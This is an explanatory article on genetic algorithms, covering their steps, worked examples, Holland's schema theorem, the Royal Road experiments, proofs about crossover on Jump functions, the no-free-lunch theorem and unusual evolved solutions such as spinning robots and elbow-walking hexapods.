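# Genetic algorithms: finding solutions without understanding the problem

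## What is a genetic algorithm, and what does it know about the problem?

A genetic algorithm is a computer method that looks for good solutions to a problem by roughly imitating breeding. It keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores each one, picks the better scorers as parents, and makes new candidates by combining parts of the parents and altering the results at random. Then it scores the new candidates and repeats the process. The uses that Mitchell (1995) lists in *Genetic Algorithms* include circuit layout, factory scheduling, setting the weights of neural networks, and finding strategies for games. The method belongs to a wider family called evolutionary search. All methods in this family vary and select candidates, but some don't combine parents.

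Several computer scientists developed the idea independently in the 1950s and 1960s. Ingo Rechenberg, for example, improved airfoils by mutating a single parent design to get a single offspring. John Holland of the University of Michigan introduced large populations and combined parents to produce offspring. According to Mitchell (1996), in *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms*, he wanted to study adaptation as it occurs in nature more than to solve any particular engineering problem. He set out the theory in 1975 in *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems*. Computer programs were harder to breed than strings of digits. Holland (1992) noted in the *Scientific American* article *Genetic Algorithms* that mating or mutating the text of a FORTRAN program usually produces something that isn't a program. John Koza, whom *Out of Control* describes as one of Holland's students, bred programs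 written as trees, which still run after their branches are swapped. This became genetic programming, the subject of his 1992 book of that name. The basic method has changed little since. *Topic Modelling Black Box Optimization* (2025) still defines a genetic algorithm by selection, crossover and mutation, though some recent systems use a language model to write the variations.

### The parts and the steps

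A candidate is one proposed solution. The encoding is the rule for writing candidates in a form that a program can cut up and alter, most often a string of 0s and 1s. Suppose a robot has to get from the entrance of a maze to the exit in at most 100 moves. Mitchell gives each move two bits (00 for backward, 01 for left, 10 for forward, 11 for right), so any string of 200 bits is a candidate route. The fitness function turns a candidate's measured behaviour into the score used for selection. In the maze, the robot follows the route and the program counts the steps between its final position and the exit. Fewer steps give a higher score.

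Three operations turn one population into the next. Selection chooses the parents and favours high scores. Recombination, or crossover, makes new candidates from parts of two or more parents. Mutation changes a few symbols at random. Mitchell puts them together like this:

1. Generate a population of *n* random strings, each *l* bits long.
2. Calculate the score *f(x)* of every string *x*.
3. Repeat the following until there are *n* offspring:
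   - Pick two parents at random, with a probability that rises with the score. The same string may be a parent more than once.
   - With probability *p<sub>c</sub>*, cut both parents at the same random point and swap the pieces. Otherwise copy the parents unchanged.
   - Flip each bit of the two offspring with a small probability *p<sub>m</sub>*.
4. Replace the old population with the offspring.
5. Return to step 2.

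Each pass is called a generation, and a run typically lasts 50 to 500 generations. Two runs with different random numbers usually differ in detail, so researchers tend to report averages over many runs. Researchers don't all agree on a definition of "genetic algorithm", and many working versions change one step or another, but most have these elements.

### One generation by hand

Mitchell works through an example with four strings of eight bits. Each string's score is the number of ones it contains, so the best candidate is 11111111. To choose parents, the program spins an imaginary roulette wheel on which each string has a slice proportional to its score. A spin lands on string *i* with probability $f_i / \sum_j f_j$, where $f_i$ is the string's score and the scores here total 12.

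| Candidate | String | Score | Chance per spin | Times chosen in four spins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 00000110 | 2 | 2/12 | 0 |
| B | 11101110 | 6 | 6/12 | 2 |
| C | 00100000 | 1 | 1/12 | 1 |
| D | 00110100 | 3 | 3/12 | 1 |

The spins pair B with D, and then B with C. C was selected once, although its expected number of selections was only one third. B and D swap the bits after the first. B and C happen not to cross, so their offspring start as copies of them. Two bits then mutate.

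| Parents | Cut | Offspring before mutation | Mutation | Final string | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and D | after bit 1 | 10110100 | bit 6 flips | 10110000 | 3 |
| B and D | after bit 1 | 01101110 | none | 01101110 | 5 |
| B and C | none | 11101110 | bit 1 flips | 01101110 | 5 |
| B and C | none | 00100000 | none | 00100000 | 1 |

The average score has gone from 12/4 to 14/4, and the best string, B with its six ones, has disappeared. (Many versions guard against this by copying the top scorers across untouched, a device known as elitism.)

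Selection raised the total number of ones from 12 to 16, counting parent B twice because it was chosen twice. Recombination left the total at 16, because a swap only moves ones from one string to another. Both mutations turned a 1 into a 0, which lowered the total to 14. But this population needs mutation to reach 11111111, because all four starting strings end in 0 and recombination can't put a 1 in that position. At the rate Mitchell gives, one flip per thousand bits, a population of four would wait about 250 generations on average for a flip there. The table shows two flips in one generation for illustration, though this would be rare at that rate. Holland describes mutation in much this way, as insurance against a population that has become too uniform to improve.

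### One number in, and everything else from people

A reader of the example can see that the score counts ones, but the algorithm receives only the numbers 2, 6, 1 and 3. If a different problem, such as tuning a pump, gave the same four strings the same scores, the algorithm would, with the same random draws, choose the same parents, cut them in the same place and flip the same bits.

Whitley (1994), in *A genetic algorithm tutorial*, pictures the problem as a black box with a row of control dials. Someone sets the dials, and the box returns a single value for how good that setting is. Doerr (2018), in *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics*, gives the formal version. A black-box algorithm may be designed for a known class of functions, but all other information about the particular problem must come from evaluating candidates. The natural measure of its efficiency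 is therefore the number of evaluations it needs before it tries an optimal candidate. Whitley points out that if one evaluation takes an hour, 10,000 take more than a year, and that is enough for only about 50 generations of 200 strings.

People supply the encoding, the operators and their rates, and the evaluator. The evaluator is everything that produces the score, including the fitness function, the test data, the simulator, the measuring instruments and the code that connects them. According to Whitley, only the encoding and the evaluation depend on the problem in most genetic algorithms; the loop of selecting, cutting and flipping can stay the same from one problem to the next.

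These choices put a good deal of human knowledge into the algorithm. The two-bit maze code includes the fact that a solution is a sequence of moves, and it rules out climbing over the wall. Smaller decisions also change how the search runs. A setting with exactly 1,200 permitted values needs 11 bits, which make 2,048 patterns, so somebody has to decide what the 848 spare patterns mean. They might receive the worst possible score or repeat legal values. *An Overview of Schema Theory* (2014) notes that the programmer's choices often decide whether the algorithm succeeds at all; with too little randomness in selection, for instance, the population may settle on an overly naive solution.

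### Two other ways of getting a solution

An algorithm can instead be designed from a theory of the problem. Its author knows how the problem is built and writes down steps that follow from that structure. Given a map of the maze, a standard path-finding program works outward from the entrance and returns a shortest route, with good grounds for believing that no shorter one exists. Given the definition "count the ones", a person can write 11111111 at once, without a population. Doerr calls this the white-box setting, in which the algorithm has full access to the data that describe the problem. The genetic algorithm attracted Holland because it removes the need to specify in advance all the features of a problem and what the program should do about them. Whitley classes it as a "weak method", meaning one that makes few assumptions, and concedes that it may not be the best tool where a good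 specialised method exists. *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms* argues that the method is superb for open-ended exploration but has no such advantage in long, deliberate design, which is what people ordinarily mean by engineering.

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, also improves a candidate little by little, but it uses the slope of the score as well as the score. At each step, it calculates a slope for each of the network's *N* adjustable weights and moves every weight a short way in the direction that helps. The rule is $\dot{x} = -\alpha \nabla U(x)$, where *U* is the loss (a score for which lower is better) and *α* sets the speed. A genetic algorithm has only one score for the whole candidate, so it has to try a change to find out whether it helps. It can therefore work where no slope exists, for instance when the score is a count of steps.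 The two methods are still related. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) took a single network, added random noise of variance *σ²* to each weight, and accepted the altered network with probability $\min(1, e^{-\beta \Delta U})$, where *ΔU* is the change in loss and *β* controls how strictly the procedure rejects harmful changes. They proved that, as the mutations become very small, the average path of this procedure is gradient descent with speed $\alpha = \beta\sigma^2/2$, even though the procedure never calculates a slope. The proof covers one network, with no population and no recombination, and Whitelam and colleagues say that more complicated evolutionary schemes do not reduce to simple gradient descent.

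### The exact sense of "without understanding"

A genetic algorithm finds solutions without understanding the problem, in the sense that it never has a model of why a candidate works and its result comes with no explanation. The simple version keeps only a list of strings between generations, and it outputs a string and a score when it stops.

The population itself is arguably a kind of knowledge. Holland argued that strings from the better regions of the search space multiply in proportion to an estimate of how good those regions are, so the make-up of the population reflects what the search has found so far. But the population records only which strings scored well, not the conditions those scores depended on, so it gives no indication of what will happen when those conditions change. Gradient descent has the same limitation, because a slope gives a direction of improvement but not the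 reason for it.

In an early experiment, the political scientist Robert Axelrod, working with Stephanie Forrest, used a genetic algorithm to look for strategies in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate with or betray each other. Mitchell explains that each candidate was a string of 70 symbols, which allowed 2<sup>70</sup> strategies, or about 10<sup>21</sup>. Of these symbols, 64 gave the reply to every possible history of the last three rounds, and six stood in for the rounds before the game began. Each strategy's score was its average payoff. The search soon reached "tit for tat", which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Later, by Holland's account, it found a strategy that also exploited opponents who kept cooperating after being betrayed. A person arrived at that description by interpreting the string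 and its games, since the output didn't include one.

People can understand a solution even if the algorithm that found it did not understand the problem. Anyone can understand 11111111, and genetic programming has a long record of producing formulas that people can read, as Zhou, Bacardit and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI*. They also distinguish two uses of "black box". A black-box optimiser works from inputs and outputs alone, whereas a black-box model is too complex for a person to follow, so a black-box optimiser can produce a solution that is not a black-box model. Explaining a finished solution is a separate job, done after the search with other tools. One reason they give for doing it is that an explanation can reveal whether a solution really solves the problem or only exploits a mistake in the problem's definition or an accidental pattern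 in the data.

### Unmodelled factors, exploits and shortcuts

Three terms describe ways a solution can score highly without solving the problem. A hypothetical tomato-sorting machine can illustrate all three. It has a conveyor belt, a camera, a scale and a row of air jets that blow the ripe tomatoes into a bin, and a genetic algorithm sets its controls.

An **unmodelled factor** is something that affects the score but is missing from the designer's description of the problem. For example, the belt in the workshop may be a little slack, so each tomato reaches the jets a few hundredths of a second late. The jet timings that score best will allow for this delay even if the description doesn't mention the slack, because the scores come from the real belt. Those timings will work well as long as the machine keeps that belt.

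An **exploit** is a way of scoring highly that the designer would reject as a solution. If the fitness function only takes off a point for every unripe tomato in the bin, then a setting that never fires the jets leaves the bin empty and gets a perfect score. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2020) observe in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that researchers often discover from what evolves that they asked for something quite different from what they thought.

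A **shortcut** is a rule that works under the conditions of training or testing and fails when they change. Suppose all the ripe tomatoes used for scoring were a large variety and all the unripe ones were a small variety. A rule based only on weight would sort every test tomato correctly, but it would classify a ripe cherry tomato as unripe.

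## Why does random variation with selection find solutions?

A random change to a candidate solution is far more likely to make it worse than to perfect it. Variation with selection can still make progress if the score rewards partial improvements, because selection then keeps each small gain and later changes build on it. The example of a 100-bit string shows how much this condition matters.

Suppose the score is the number of ones and the search starts from 100 zeros. At each step it flips one randomly chosen bit, keeps the new string if the score is higher, and otherwise goes back to the old one. (This is a search with a single parent and no recombination.) When *m* zeros are left, a flip hits one of them with probability *m*/100, so the next improvement takes 100/*m* flips on average. The search needs one improvement for every value of *m* from 100 down to 1, which makes

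$$\sum_{m=1}^{100}\frac{100}{m} = 100\left(1+\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\cdots+\frac{1}{100}\right) \approx 519 \text{ flips.}$$

The sum in brackets is called the 100th harmonic number and is about 5.19. The first flip always succeeds, while finding the last remaining zero takes 100 flips on average.

Now suppose the perfect string scores 1 and every other string scores 0. Until the search finds the perfect string, every evaluation returns 0, so the scores can't guide the next guess. The one-bit search would never leave its starting point, because no flip from 100 zeros raises the score. The best policy is to try strings in any order without repeating one. If each of the 2<sup>100</sup> possible strings is equally likely to be the perfect one, this takes an average of (2<sup>100</sup> + 1)/2 evaluations, or about 6 × 10<sup>29</sup>. A computer that scored a billion strings a second would need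 about 20 trillion years. Adrian Thompson, who evolved electronic circuits in the 1990s, also made no progress with an all-or-nothing score.

Most practical scores include some partial credit, but it can reward changes that lead away from the best solution. If a 100-bit string scores one point for each zero, except that a string of all ones scores 101, the one-bit search will almost always climb to 100 zeros and stop there. Researchers call such scores deceptive.

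### Holland's schema theorem

The one-bit search builds on a single string. Holland's theory explains what a population adds in terms of patterns that many strings can share. Mitchell, Forrest and Holland (1992), in *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms*, describe the genetic algorithm as an implicit search through these patterns, or schemas. A schema is a string with wild cards. For example, `111*****` fits every eight-bit string that begins with three ones, and each such string is an instance of it. The order of a schema *H*, written *o(H)*, is its number of fixed positions, here 3. Its defining length *d(H)* is the distance between the first and last fixed positions, here 2. Any eight-bit string is an instance of 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 schemas, since each position can be fixed or wild, so scoring one string adds a little evidence about all 256. Holland called this implicit parallelism.

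The schema theorem gives a lower bound on the average number of instances of *H* in the next generation:

$$E[m(H,t+1)] \;\ge\; m(H,t)\,\frac{f(H,t)}{\bar f(t)}\left[1-p_c\,\frac{d(H)}{l-1}\right](1-p_m)^{o(H)}$$

Here *m(H,t)* is the number of instances in generation *t*, *f(H,t)* is their average score, and $\bar f(t)$ is the average score of the whole population. As before, *l* is the length of the strings, and *p<sub>c</sub>* and *p<sub>m</sub>* are the probabilities of crossover and mutation. *E* is the average over all the random draws.

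The right-hand side follows the steps of the algorithm. In a population of *n* strings, one spin of the roulette wheel lands on some instance of *H* with probability $m(H,t)f(H,t)/(n\bar f)$, so *n* spins select $m(H,t)f(H,t)/\bar f$ instances on average. Crossover can cut a string in *l* − 1 places, and *d(H)* of them lie between the schema's first and last fixed positions. A cut anywhere else leaves the schema whole in one of the two offspring, so a share of at least $1-p_c\,d(H)/(l-1)$ survives. Mutation leaves all the fixed bits unchanged with probability $(1-p_m)^{o(H)}$. The result is a lower bound because a cut inside the schema doesn't break it if the other parent supplies the same bits, and because crossover and mutation sometimes create new instances.

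In Mitchell's worked example, where the four strings score 3 on average, only 11101110 is an instance of `111*****`. It scores 6, so selection makes two copies on average. With *p<sub>c</sub>* = 0.7 and *p<sub>m</sub>* = 0.001, the bound is 2 × (1 − 0.7 × 2/7) × 0.999<sup>3</sup>, or about 1.6 instances. The same string is also an instance of `1*****1*`, which has only two fixed bits, but they are six places apart. Its bound is 2 × (1 − 0.7 × 6/7) × 0.999<sup>2</sup>, or about 0.8. So a short pattern with a good score should multiply on average under this kind of crossover, but a long one may not. Individual generations can differ from the average. In the one Mitchell works through, selection did make two copies of 11101110, but a cut then broke the `111` pattern in one copy and a mutation broke it in the other.

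A schema that multiplied by 1.6 every generation would increase about a hundredfold in ten generations. This growth can't last long, because the population's average score rises as the schema's instances spread, and the ratio $f(H,t)/\bar f(t)$ shrinks towards 1.

The theorem has a more serious limit as an explanation of why genetic algorithms succeed. Its derivation doesn't depend on what the scores mean, so it would hold even if every string had a random positive score. On such a problem, a genetic algorithm would do no better on average than guessing. The theorem also doesn't explain how good new patterns arise. As Mitchell and colleagues point out, it treats crossover only as something that slows the spread of good schemas.

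### The building-block hypothesis and the Royal Road

The building-block hypothesis is a separate claim that gives recombination a constructive role. Under this hypothesis, crossover combines short, high-scoring schemas from different parents into longer, even higher-scoring ones. Many users of genetic algorithms inferred that the method would beat hill climbing (improving a single candidate by small changes) on a wide range of hard problems. In 1992 Mitchell, Forrest and Holland called this a "folk theorem" with no firm theoretical grounding, and they designed a problem on which a genetic algorithm should beat hill climbing if it did so anywhere.

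Their Royal Road function scores strings of 64 bits, divided into eight blocks of eight. A block of all ones earns 8 points, and an incomplete block earns nothing. Each complete quarter of the string earns a bonus of 16 points, each complete half a bonus of 32, and the complete string a further 64, so the perfect string scores 256. The genetic algorithm had a population of 128, and they ran each method 50 times. Two years later, *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, by Mitchell, Holland and Forrest, reported 200 runs on R1, a simpler function that keeps the eight blocks but drops the bonuses.

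| Function | Method | Average effort to reach the perfect string |
|---|---|---|
| 1992, all bonuses | Genetic algorithm | 590 generations |
| 1992, all bonuses | Genetic algorithm without crossover | 1,022 generations |
| 1992, all bonuses | Hill climbing | Never, in 256,000 evaluations |
| 1992, no bonus for quarters or halves | Genetic algorithm | 427 generations |
| R1 | Genetic algorithm | 61,334 evaluations |
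| R1 | Steepest-ascent and next-ascent hill climbing | Never, in 256,000 evaluations |
| R1 | Random-mutation hill climbing | 6,179 evaluations |

The first results seemed to support the hypothesis. Crossover cut the number of generations by more than 40 per cent, and hill climbing never got past 38 per cent of the maximum score. But the bonuses for quarters and halves, which the experimenters had included as stepping stones, slowed the genetic algorithm down. A string with one complete quarter scores 32 (two blocks at 8 each, plus 16), while a string with one complete block scores 8. Within a few generations the higher-scoring string's descendants take over almost the whole population and carry with them whatever zeros it had in its other positions, which the experimenters call hitchhiking. Blocks that other strings had already completed die out, and the algorithm has to find them again.

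The R1 results were worse for the folk theorem, because a hill climber beat the genetic algorithm by a factor of about ten. The decisive difference among the three hill climbers was whether they accepted flips that left the score unchanged. Steepest ascent tries all 64 single flips and takes the best, and next ascent takes the first improvement it finds. Both accept a flip only if it raises the score. On R1 that requires a block with seven ones already in place, so most of the time these two methods find no improvement and restart from a new random string. Random-mutation hill climbing flips one random bit and keeps the result if the score is higher *or equal*. Mitchell and Forrest explain in *Fitness Landscapes* that this lets it explore plateaus, regions where every string has the same score. It drifts across a plateau until it happens to complete a block, then keeps the block because any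 flip that breaks it lowers the score.

The genetic algorithm's apparent advantage over hill climbing in 1992 therefore depended a good deal on which version of hill climbing it was compared with. The same caution applies to newer claims for evolutionary search, including systems that use language models to write candidate solutions. For those systems, the simple baseline is repeated sampling from the same model.

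Mitchell and colleagues could also predict the hill climber's time. A single block of eight takes it 301.2 evaluations on average. When *j* of the eight blocks are still missing, only a fraction *j*/8 of the flips land in them and the rest are wasted, so the next block takes about 301.2 × 8/*j*. The total is

$$301.2 \times 8\left(1+\frac{1}{2}+\cdots+\frac{1}{8}\right) \approx 6{,}549,$$

which is close to the 6,179 they measured. It is the same sum as for the 100 bits, with blocks in place of bits.

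They then asked how fast a genetic algorithm would be if it worked exactly as the building-block hypothesis describes. Their idealised version draws a new random string at every step. Whenever that string contains a block not yet found, the algorithm immediately crosses it into a saved string, which accumulates all the blocks. Each random string has a 1 in 256 chance of containing any given block and tests all eight blocks at once, so finding them all takes an average of about 256 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8), or roughly 700 evaluations. For *N* blocks, the idealised algorithm is about *N* times as fast as the hill climber. It is useless in practice because it requires a list of the blocks in advance, and that list already gives the solution.

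A real genetic algorithm can approach this speed only if its population keeps supplying new samples of every block. This requires a large population, plenty of mutation and selection slow enough to limit hitchhiking. But selection must also be strong enough to keep the blocks already found, and heavy mutation destroys them. Mitchell and colleagues tried to balance these requirements with a 128-bit function called R4, whose score rises by only 0.2 for each new level of assembly. With a population of 500, the genetic algorithm reached the second and third levels much faster than random-mutation hill climbing did, and reached the third about twice as often. Neither method reached the fourth and last level within a million evaluations.

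On preliminary evidence, the experimenters got recombination to win after they redesigned the problem and slowed selection. This gives some support to building blocks as a mechanism, but not to the folk theorem. Years later, *Potholes on the Royal Road* (Belding, 2001) still described the validity of the building-block hypothesis as controversial, even though people continued to use it to justify claims about evolutionary algorithms.

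### A problem where recombination provably helps

R1 suits a hill climber because the climber can complete the blocks in any order without ever accepting a lower score. Theorists have proved that recombination has a large advantage on some problems where a single string would have to cross a gap in the scores. Their usual test case is a function called Jump. *Parent Selection Mechanisms in Elitist Crossover-Based Algorithms* (Opris and Antipov, 2026) defines it on strings of *n* bits. A string scores *k* plus its number of ones, unless it has at least one zero but fewer than *k*, in which case it scores only its number of zeros.

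With *n* = 100 and *k* = 4, the score rises with each added one until the string has 96 ones and scores 100. Getting that far is easy. Strings with 97, 98 and 99 ones score only 3, 2 and 1, and the score recovers only when all four missing ones are in place, giving the perfect string a score of 104.

An algorithm that uses mutation alone has to flip those four zeros and nothing else in one step. If each bit flips with probability 1/100, this happens with probability (1/100)<sup>4</sup> × (99/100)<sup>96</sup>, or about once in 260 million attempts. In general, the time grows in proportion to *n<sup>k</sup>*.

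Two parents that each have 96 ones, but have their zeros in different places, differ in eight positions. In each of these, one parent has a one. Uniform crossover takes every bit from either parent with equal probability, so the child receives all eight ones with probability (1/2)<sup>8</sup> = 1/256. Mutation then leaves the child unchanged about 37 per cent of the time, so two such parents produce the perfect string about once in 700 attempts.

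Two such parents are hard to get because selection fills a population with close relatives, which tend to have their zeros in the same places. Crossing them changes little. In 2002 Jansen and Wegener proved that a genetic algorithm could nevertheless solve Jump quickly. *The Runtime of the Compact Genetic Algorithm on Jump Functions* (2019) gives their bound as $O(\mu n^2k^3 + 2^{2k}/p_c)$ evaluations, where *μ* is the population size and *O* means "at most a constant times". The proof requires the crossover probability $p_c$ to be of order 1/(*kn*) or less, far below what people use in practice. With crossover that rare, mutation has time to spread the population over many different strings with 96 ones, and an occasional crossing can then combine two of them.

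Progress has been slower at ordinary crossover rates. *Escaping Local Optima using Crossover with Emergent or Reinforced Diversity* (2016) proves that crossover followed by mutation can suddenly increase diversity, making the search faster than mutation alone by a factor of at least order *n*/log *n*. For the standard algorithm, which has no special measures to keep the population diverse, the best proven bound still contains the term *n*<sup>*k*−1</sup>.

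Opris and Antipov changed how the algorithm picks its parents. When it regularly crosses the two strings that differ in the most positions, and the population is of suitable size, the expected time falls to $O(k4^k n\log n)$. For *k* = 4, the time grows no faster than *n* log *n*, while the bound for the standard algorithm grows as *n*<sup>3</sup> and the time for mutation alone grows as *n*<sup>4</sup>. These expressions leave out constant factors, so they don't give the number of evaluations for a particular *n*. Earlier proofs mostly treated crossover as reducing diversity, which mutation then had to restore. In this proof, mutation occasionally increases the distance between two strings, and crossover then produces more pairs at that distance, so the population is unlikely to lose the gain before mutation increases the distance again.

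Crossover generally makes a population more uniform. *Diversity-Preserving Exploitation of Crossover* (2025) points out that this loss of diversity does no harm on Jump, because the successful crossover ends the search. A problem that required several successful crossovers would need a new supply of varied parents after each one. Theorists have also proved that crossover helps on other problems, such as the closest-string problem, which asks for a string as near as possible to every member of a given set. The proven gain is smaller when fitness is simply the number of ones in the string.

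### No free lunch

Since each of these proofs concerns one kind of problem, it is natural to hope for an algorithm that is better on all kinds. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that there isn't one. For any two search algorithms *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub>,

$$\sum_f P(d_m^y \mid f,m,a_1)=\sum_f P(d_m^y \mid f,m,a_2).$$

Here *f* is a scoring function, *m* is the number of different candidates tried so far, and $d_m^y$ is the sequence of scores they received. The sum runs over every possible scoring function. If every function is weighted equally, all algorithms are equally likely to produce any given sequence of scores.

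The four strings of two bits show why. If each can score 0 or 1, there are 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 possible scoring functions. Whichever string an algorithm tries first, 8 of the 16 functions give it a 1. Among the 8 that give it a 0, each untried string scores 1 in exactly 4. So any algorithm, whether it climbs hills, guesses at random, or goes downhill, finds a 1 within two evaluations on 12 of the 16 functions. The scores already seen carry no information about the others, because the full set of functions includes every possible combination of the remaining scores equally often.

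The theorem assumes that the sets of candidates and scores are finite, which they always are on a digital computer. The comparison counts only evaluations of new candidates, so trying the same string twice, as genetic algorithms often do, doesn't count against an algorithm. The comparison is based on the scores the algorithms find, ignores computing time, and gives equal weight to every possible function.

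The assumption that every function deserves equal weight is doubtful. With strings of 100 bits and 101 possible scores, there are 101 to the power 2<sup>100</sup> functions, and nearly all of them are patternless tables that nobody could write down or would want to optimise. Wolpert and Macready agree that the problems people face are not a fair sample of this set, but they insist that the existence of structure alone is no reason to prefer a particular algorithm, because somebody has to know what the structure is and build it into the search. In support, they note that algorithms again perform equally well on average if one averages over all the ways in which some problems might be more common than others.

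This second average is arguably as artificial as the first. Engineers have long found that a small change to a design usually makes a small change to its performance, which is a fair reason to try local search before guessing. But we still have to know which changes are small. Suppose we take the count-of-ones score for 100 bits and shuffle the scores at random among the 2<sup>100</sup> strings. The scores are as finely graded as before, and the same number of strings have each score. But a single flip now leads to a string with an unrelated score, so the search that needed 519 flips no longer works. Averaged over all such shuffles, every algorithm again performs equally well. Graded scores are therefore useful only if the operators tend to turn good candidates into other good ones. Wolpert and Macready describe the general point geometrically, in terms of how well an algorithm is aligned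 with the distribution of problems it meets.

People supply this alignment to a genetic algorithm's "blind" search, often through choices that look clerical. Suppose a string represents a whole number. In ordinary binary code, 7 is 0111 and 8 is 1000, so moving from 7 to 8 requires flipping all four bits at once. In a Gray code, in which neighbouring numbers always differ by one bit, 7 is 0100 and 8 is 1100. The numbers and their scores stay the same, but a single mutation can now make the step. Mitchell and colleagues note that Gray codes can greatly improve performance on some problems.

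The order of the bits matters in a similar way. In R1 the eight bits of a block sit side by side, so a random cut falls inside a given block with probability 7/63, or 1 in 9. If each block had instead consisted of every eighth bit, the probability would have been 56/63, or 8 in 9. Random-mutation hill climbing would have taken just as long on average, since it flips bits regardless of position, but one-point crossover would have cut through most of the blocks it was supposed to assemble. To lay out a string well for one-point crossover, a person has to know, or guess correctly, which parts of a solution belong together.

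## Why do evolved solutions differ from designed ones?

Engineers usually know which parts of a solution belong together because they divided it into those parts. A genetic algorithm makes no such division unless someone builds one into the encoding, which is one reason its results can look strange. Another reason is that the search tends to find whatever kind of solution is most common among the possible candidates, and that may not be the kind found in textbooks. The algorithm also lacks the habits and prejudices that lead designers to leave some possibilities untried.

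### Dividing a system into parts

A system of 100 components has 4,950 pairs that might affect each other, too many for a person to keep track of. Suppose an engineer groups the components into ten modules of ten and lets the modules affect each other only through agreed connections. That leaves 450 pairs of components within modules and 45 pairs of modules, or 495 in all. The engineer can now understand, test and repair one module at a time, but loses any benefit the other interactions might have brought.

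Selection doesn't reason about the parts, so it isn't bound by these limits and keeps any interaction that raises the score. For instance, nearby metal changes how an antenna radiates, and Linden, Hornby and colleagues note that designers find it very difficult to allow for surrounding structures by hand. An evolutionary search can allow for them if the simulation includes them. Some evolved circuits have used physical effects that circuit designers ordinarily ignore.

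An evolved solution can also interact with the software that runs it. Lehman and colleagues describe how Babak Hodjat tested a computing platform on the multiplexer problem, where a set of rules must pass on one of several input signals and ignore the rest. The search produced a set that seemed to have too few rules to do the job. The experimenters suspected a fault in the scoring, so they tried the rules on every possible input, but the answers were all correct. The rules depended on the order in which the logic engine evaluated them.

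A simpler case shows how ordering rules can reduce the number needed. Suppose the output should be 1 unless three switches are all on. If every rule has to be true by itself, this takes four rules: "all on gives 0", and for each switch, "this switch off gives 1". If the engine stops at the first rule that applies, two are enough: "all on gives 0", then "anything gives 1". The second rule is false by itself, but it works here because the first rule has already handled the case where all the switches are on.

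Evolved solutions are harder to understand than designed ones. Jason Lohn, who led NASA's work on evolved hardware, told Salon in *When machines breed* (2004) that engineers fall into two schools. One accepts a black box if it works, and the other needs to understand what is inside. He said he couldn't really help the second school, because "a lot of times, we don't know what's in there".

### The most common kind of solution

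Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici's light-seeking robots show what a search finds when one kind of solution is much more common than another. The experiment, which Watson, Ficici and Pollack (2002), in *Embodied Evolution*, describe, put eight small robots in a pen of 130 by 200 centimetres with a lamp in the middle. Each robot had two motors, two light sensors and a neural network with four adjustable weights. The network received a single bit *s*, which was 1 if the left sensor was the brighter one and 0 otherwise. It set the speed of each motor by the rule

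$$v = b + ws,$$

where *b* and *w* are that motor's two weights. Each weight was a whole number from −8 to 7, so there were 16<sup>4</sup> = 65,536 possible controllers.

The robots ran the search themselves, without a central computer. Each robot kept an "energy" score, which rose when it reached the lamp. The higher the score, the more often the robot broadcast one of its weights, slightly mutated, to robots within a few centimetres, and the less often it accepted a weight from them. After reaching the lamp, a robot moved to a random place at the edge of the pen and started again.

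In the textbook solution, from Valentino Braitenberg's book *Vehicles*, the light on each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, which steers the robot towards the lamp. Because the network received only one bit, Watson and colleagues had to use a cruder version for comparison. Their hand-designed robot curved left or right depending on which sensor received more light, using the best weights they could find by tuning.

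Many evolved robots moved in ways that differed from the textbook solution. Some turned continually in one direction and changed the tightness of the curve with the sensor reading, spinning their way to the lamp. Others reversed along a short arc to correct their heading, or backed into the light while facing the dark. The experimenters found that spinning took up an extremely large part of the search space and the textbook solution a tiny part.

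Counting the settings helps to explain this. If the two motors are identical, the robot turns the same way for both sensor readings in 45,800 of the 65,536 settings, or 70 per cent. It turns opposite ways in 13,160 settings, or 20 per cent, and in half of those it turns away from the brighter side. In the remaining settings, at least one reading produces no turn. A robot that always turns the same way reaches the lamp only if its curve also changes by a suitable amount, but there are many ways to get this right, whereas the textbook robot has to balance a slight turn one way against a slight turn the other.

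If one kind of solution makes up 5 per cent of all candidates and another makes up 0.5 per cent, random sampling will find the more common kind before the other ten times out of eleven. Mutation adds to this advantage, because a candidate in a large region of the search space is more likely to stay in that region after a small change. The starting point also matters. All the robots began with weights of zero, and a mutation changed a weight by at most one, so the population could reach weights far from zero only gradually.

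The evolved robots reached the lamp about as often as the hand-designed ones, or slightly more often. Watson and colleagues give a probability of 0.935 that evolution did better, just short of the usual 95 per cent standard. Lehman and colleagues, including Watson, later made a stronger case for spinning. It still worked at high motor speeds, at which the hand-designed robot couldn't correct its heading quickly enough. It also coped better with differences between individual robots and was less likely to get stuck in corners. The size of the region may explain part of this robustness. A slightly weak motor has much the same effect as a small change in the weights, which matters less in the middle of a large region.

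This also helps to explain why evolved solutions often contain useless parts. Lohn recalled accidentally cutting sizeable portions out of evolved circuits with little effect. Suppose a program has ten instructions, all necessary, and a mutation alters one at random. It is certain to hit a necessary instruction. If the program also contains 90 instructions that do nothing, the chance falls to one in ten. The longer program scores no better, but more of its offspring work, so its descendants spread. Researchers in genetic programming call this growth bloat. It eventually slows the search down, because the useless instructions also make it less likely that a mutation will improve the program.

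### Solutions that designers rule out

A search can also find a solution that its designers overlooked because they assumed it was impossible. In 2015 Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after it was damaged. They planned to give it a large set of gaits from a simulator, so that it could try a few and settle on one that still worked. It could do this in under two minutes.

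They built the repertoire with MAP-Elites. Unlike an ordinary genetic algorithm, which searches for the highest score overall, MAP-Elites searches for the highest score in each cell of a grid. The score was speed, and the grid had six dimensions, one for the share of time each foot touched the ground. With five levels per foot, for example, there would be 5<sup>6</sup> = 15,625 cells. The algorithm alters a stored gait, simulates the new one to find its speed and cell, and stores it if that cell is empty or holds a slower gait.

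One cell in the grid was for a robot whose feet never touched the ground. The team assumed it would stay empty, but the algorithm filled it with a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The grid covered every combination, so it included this one, which a person listing gaits worth looking for would probably have left out.

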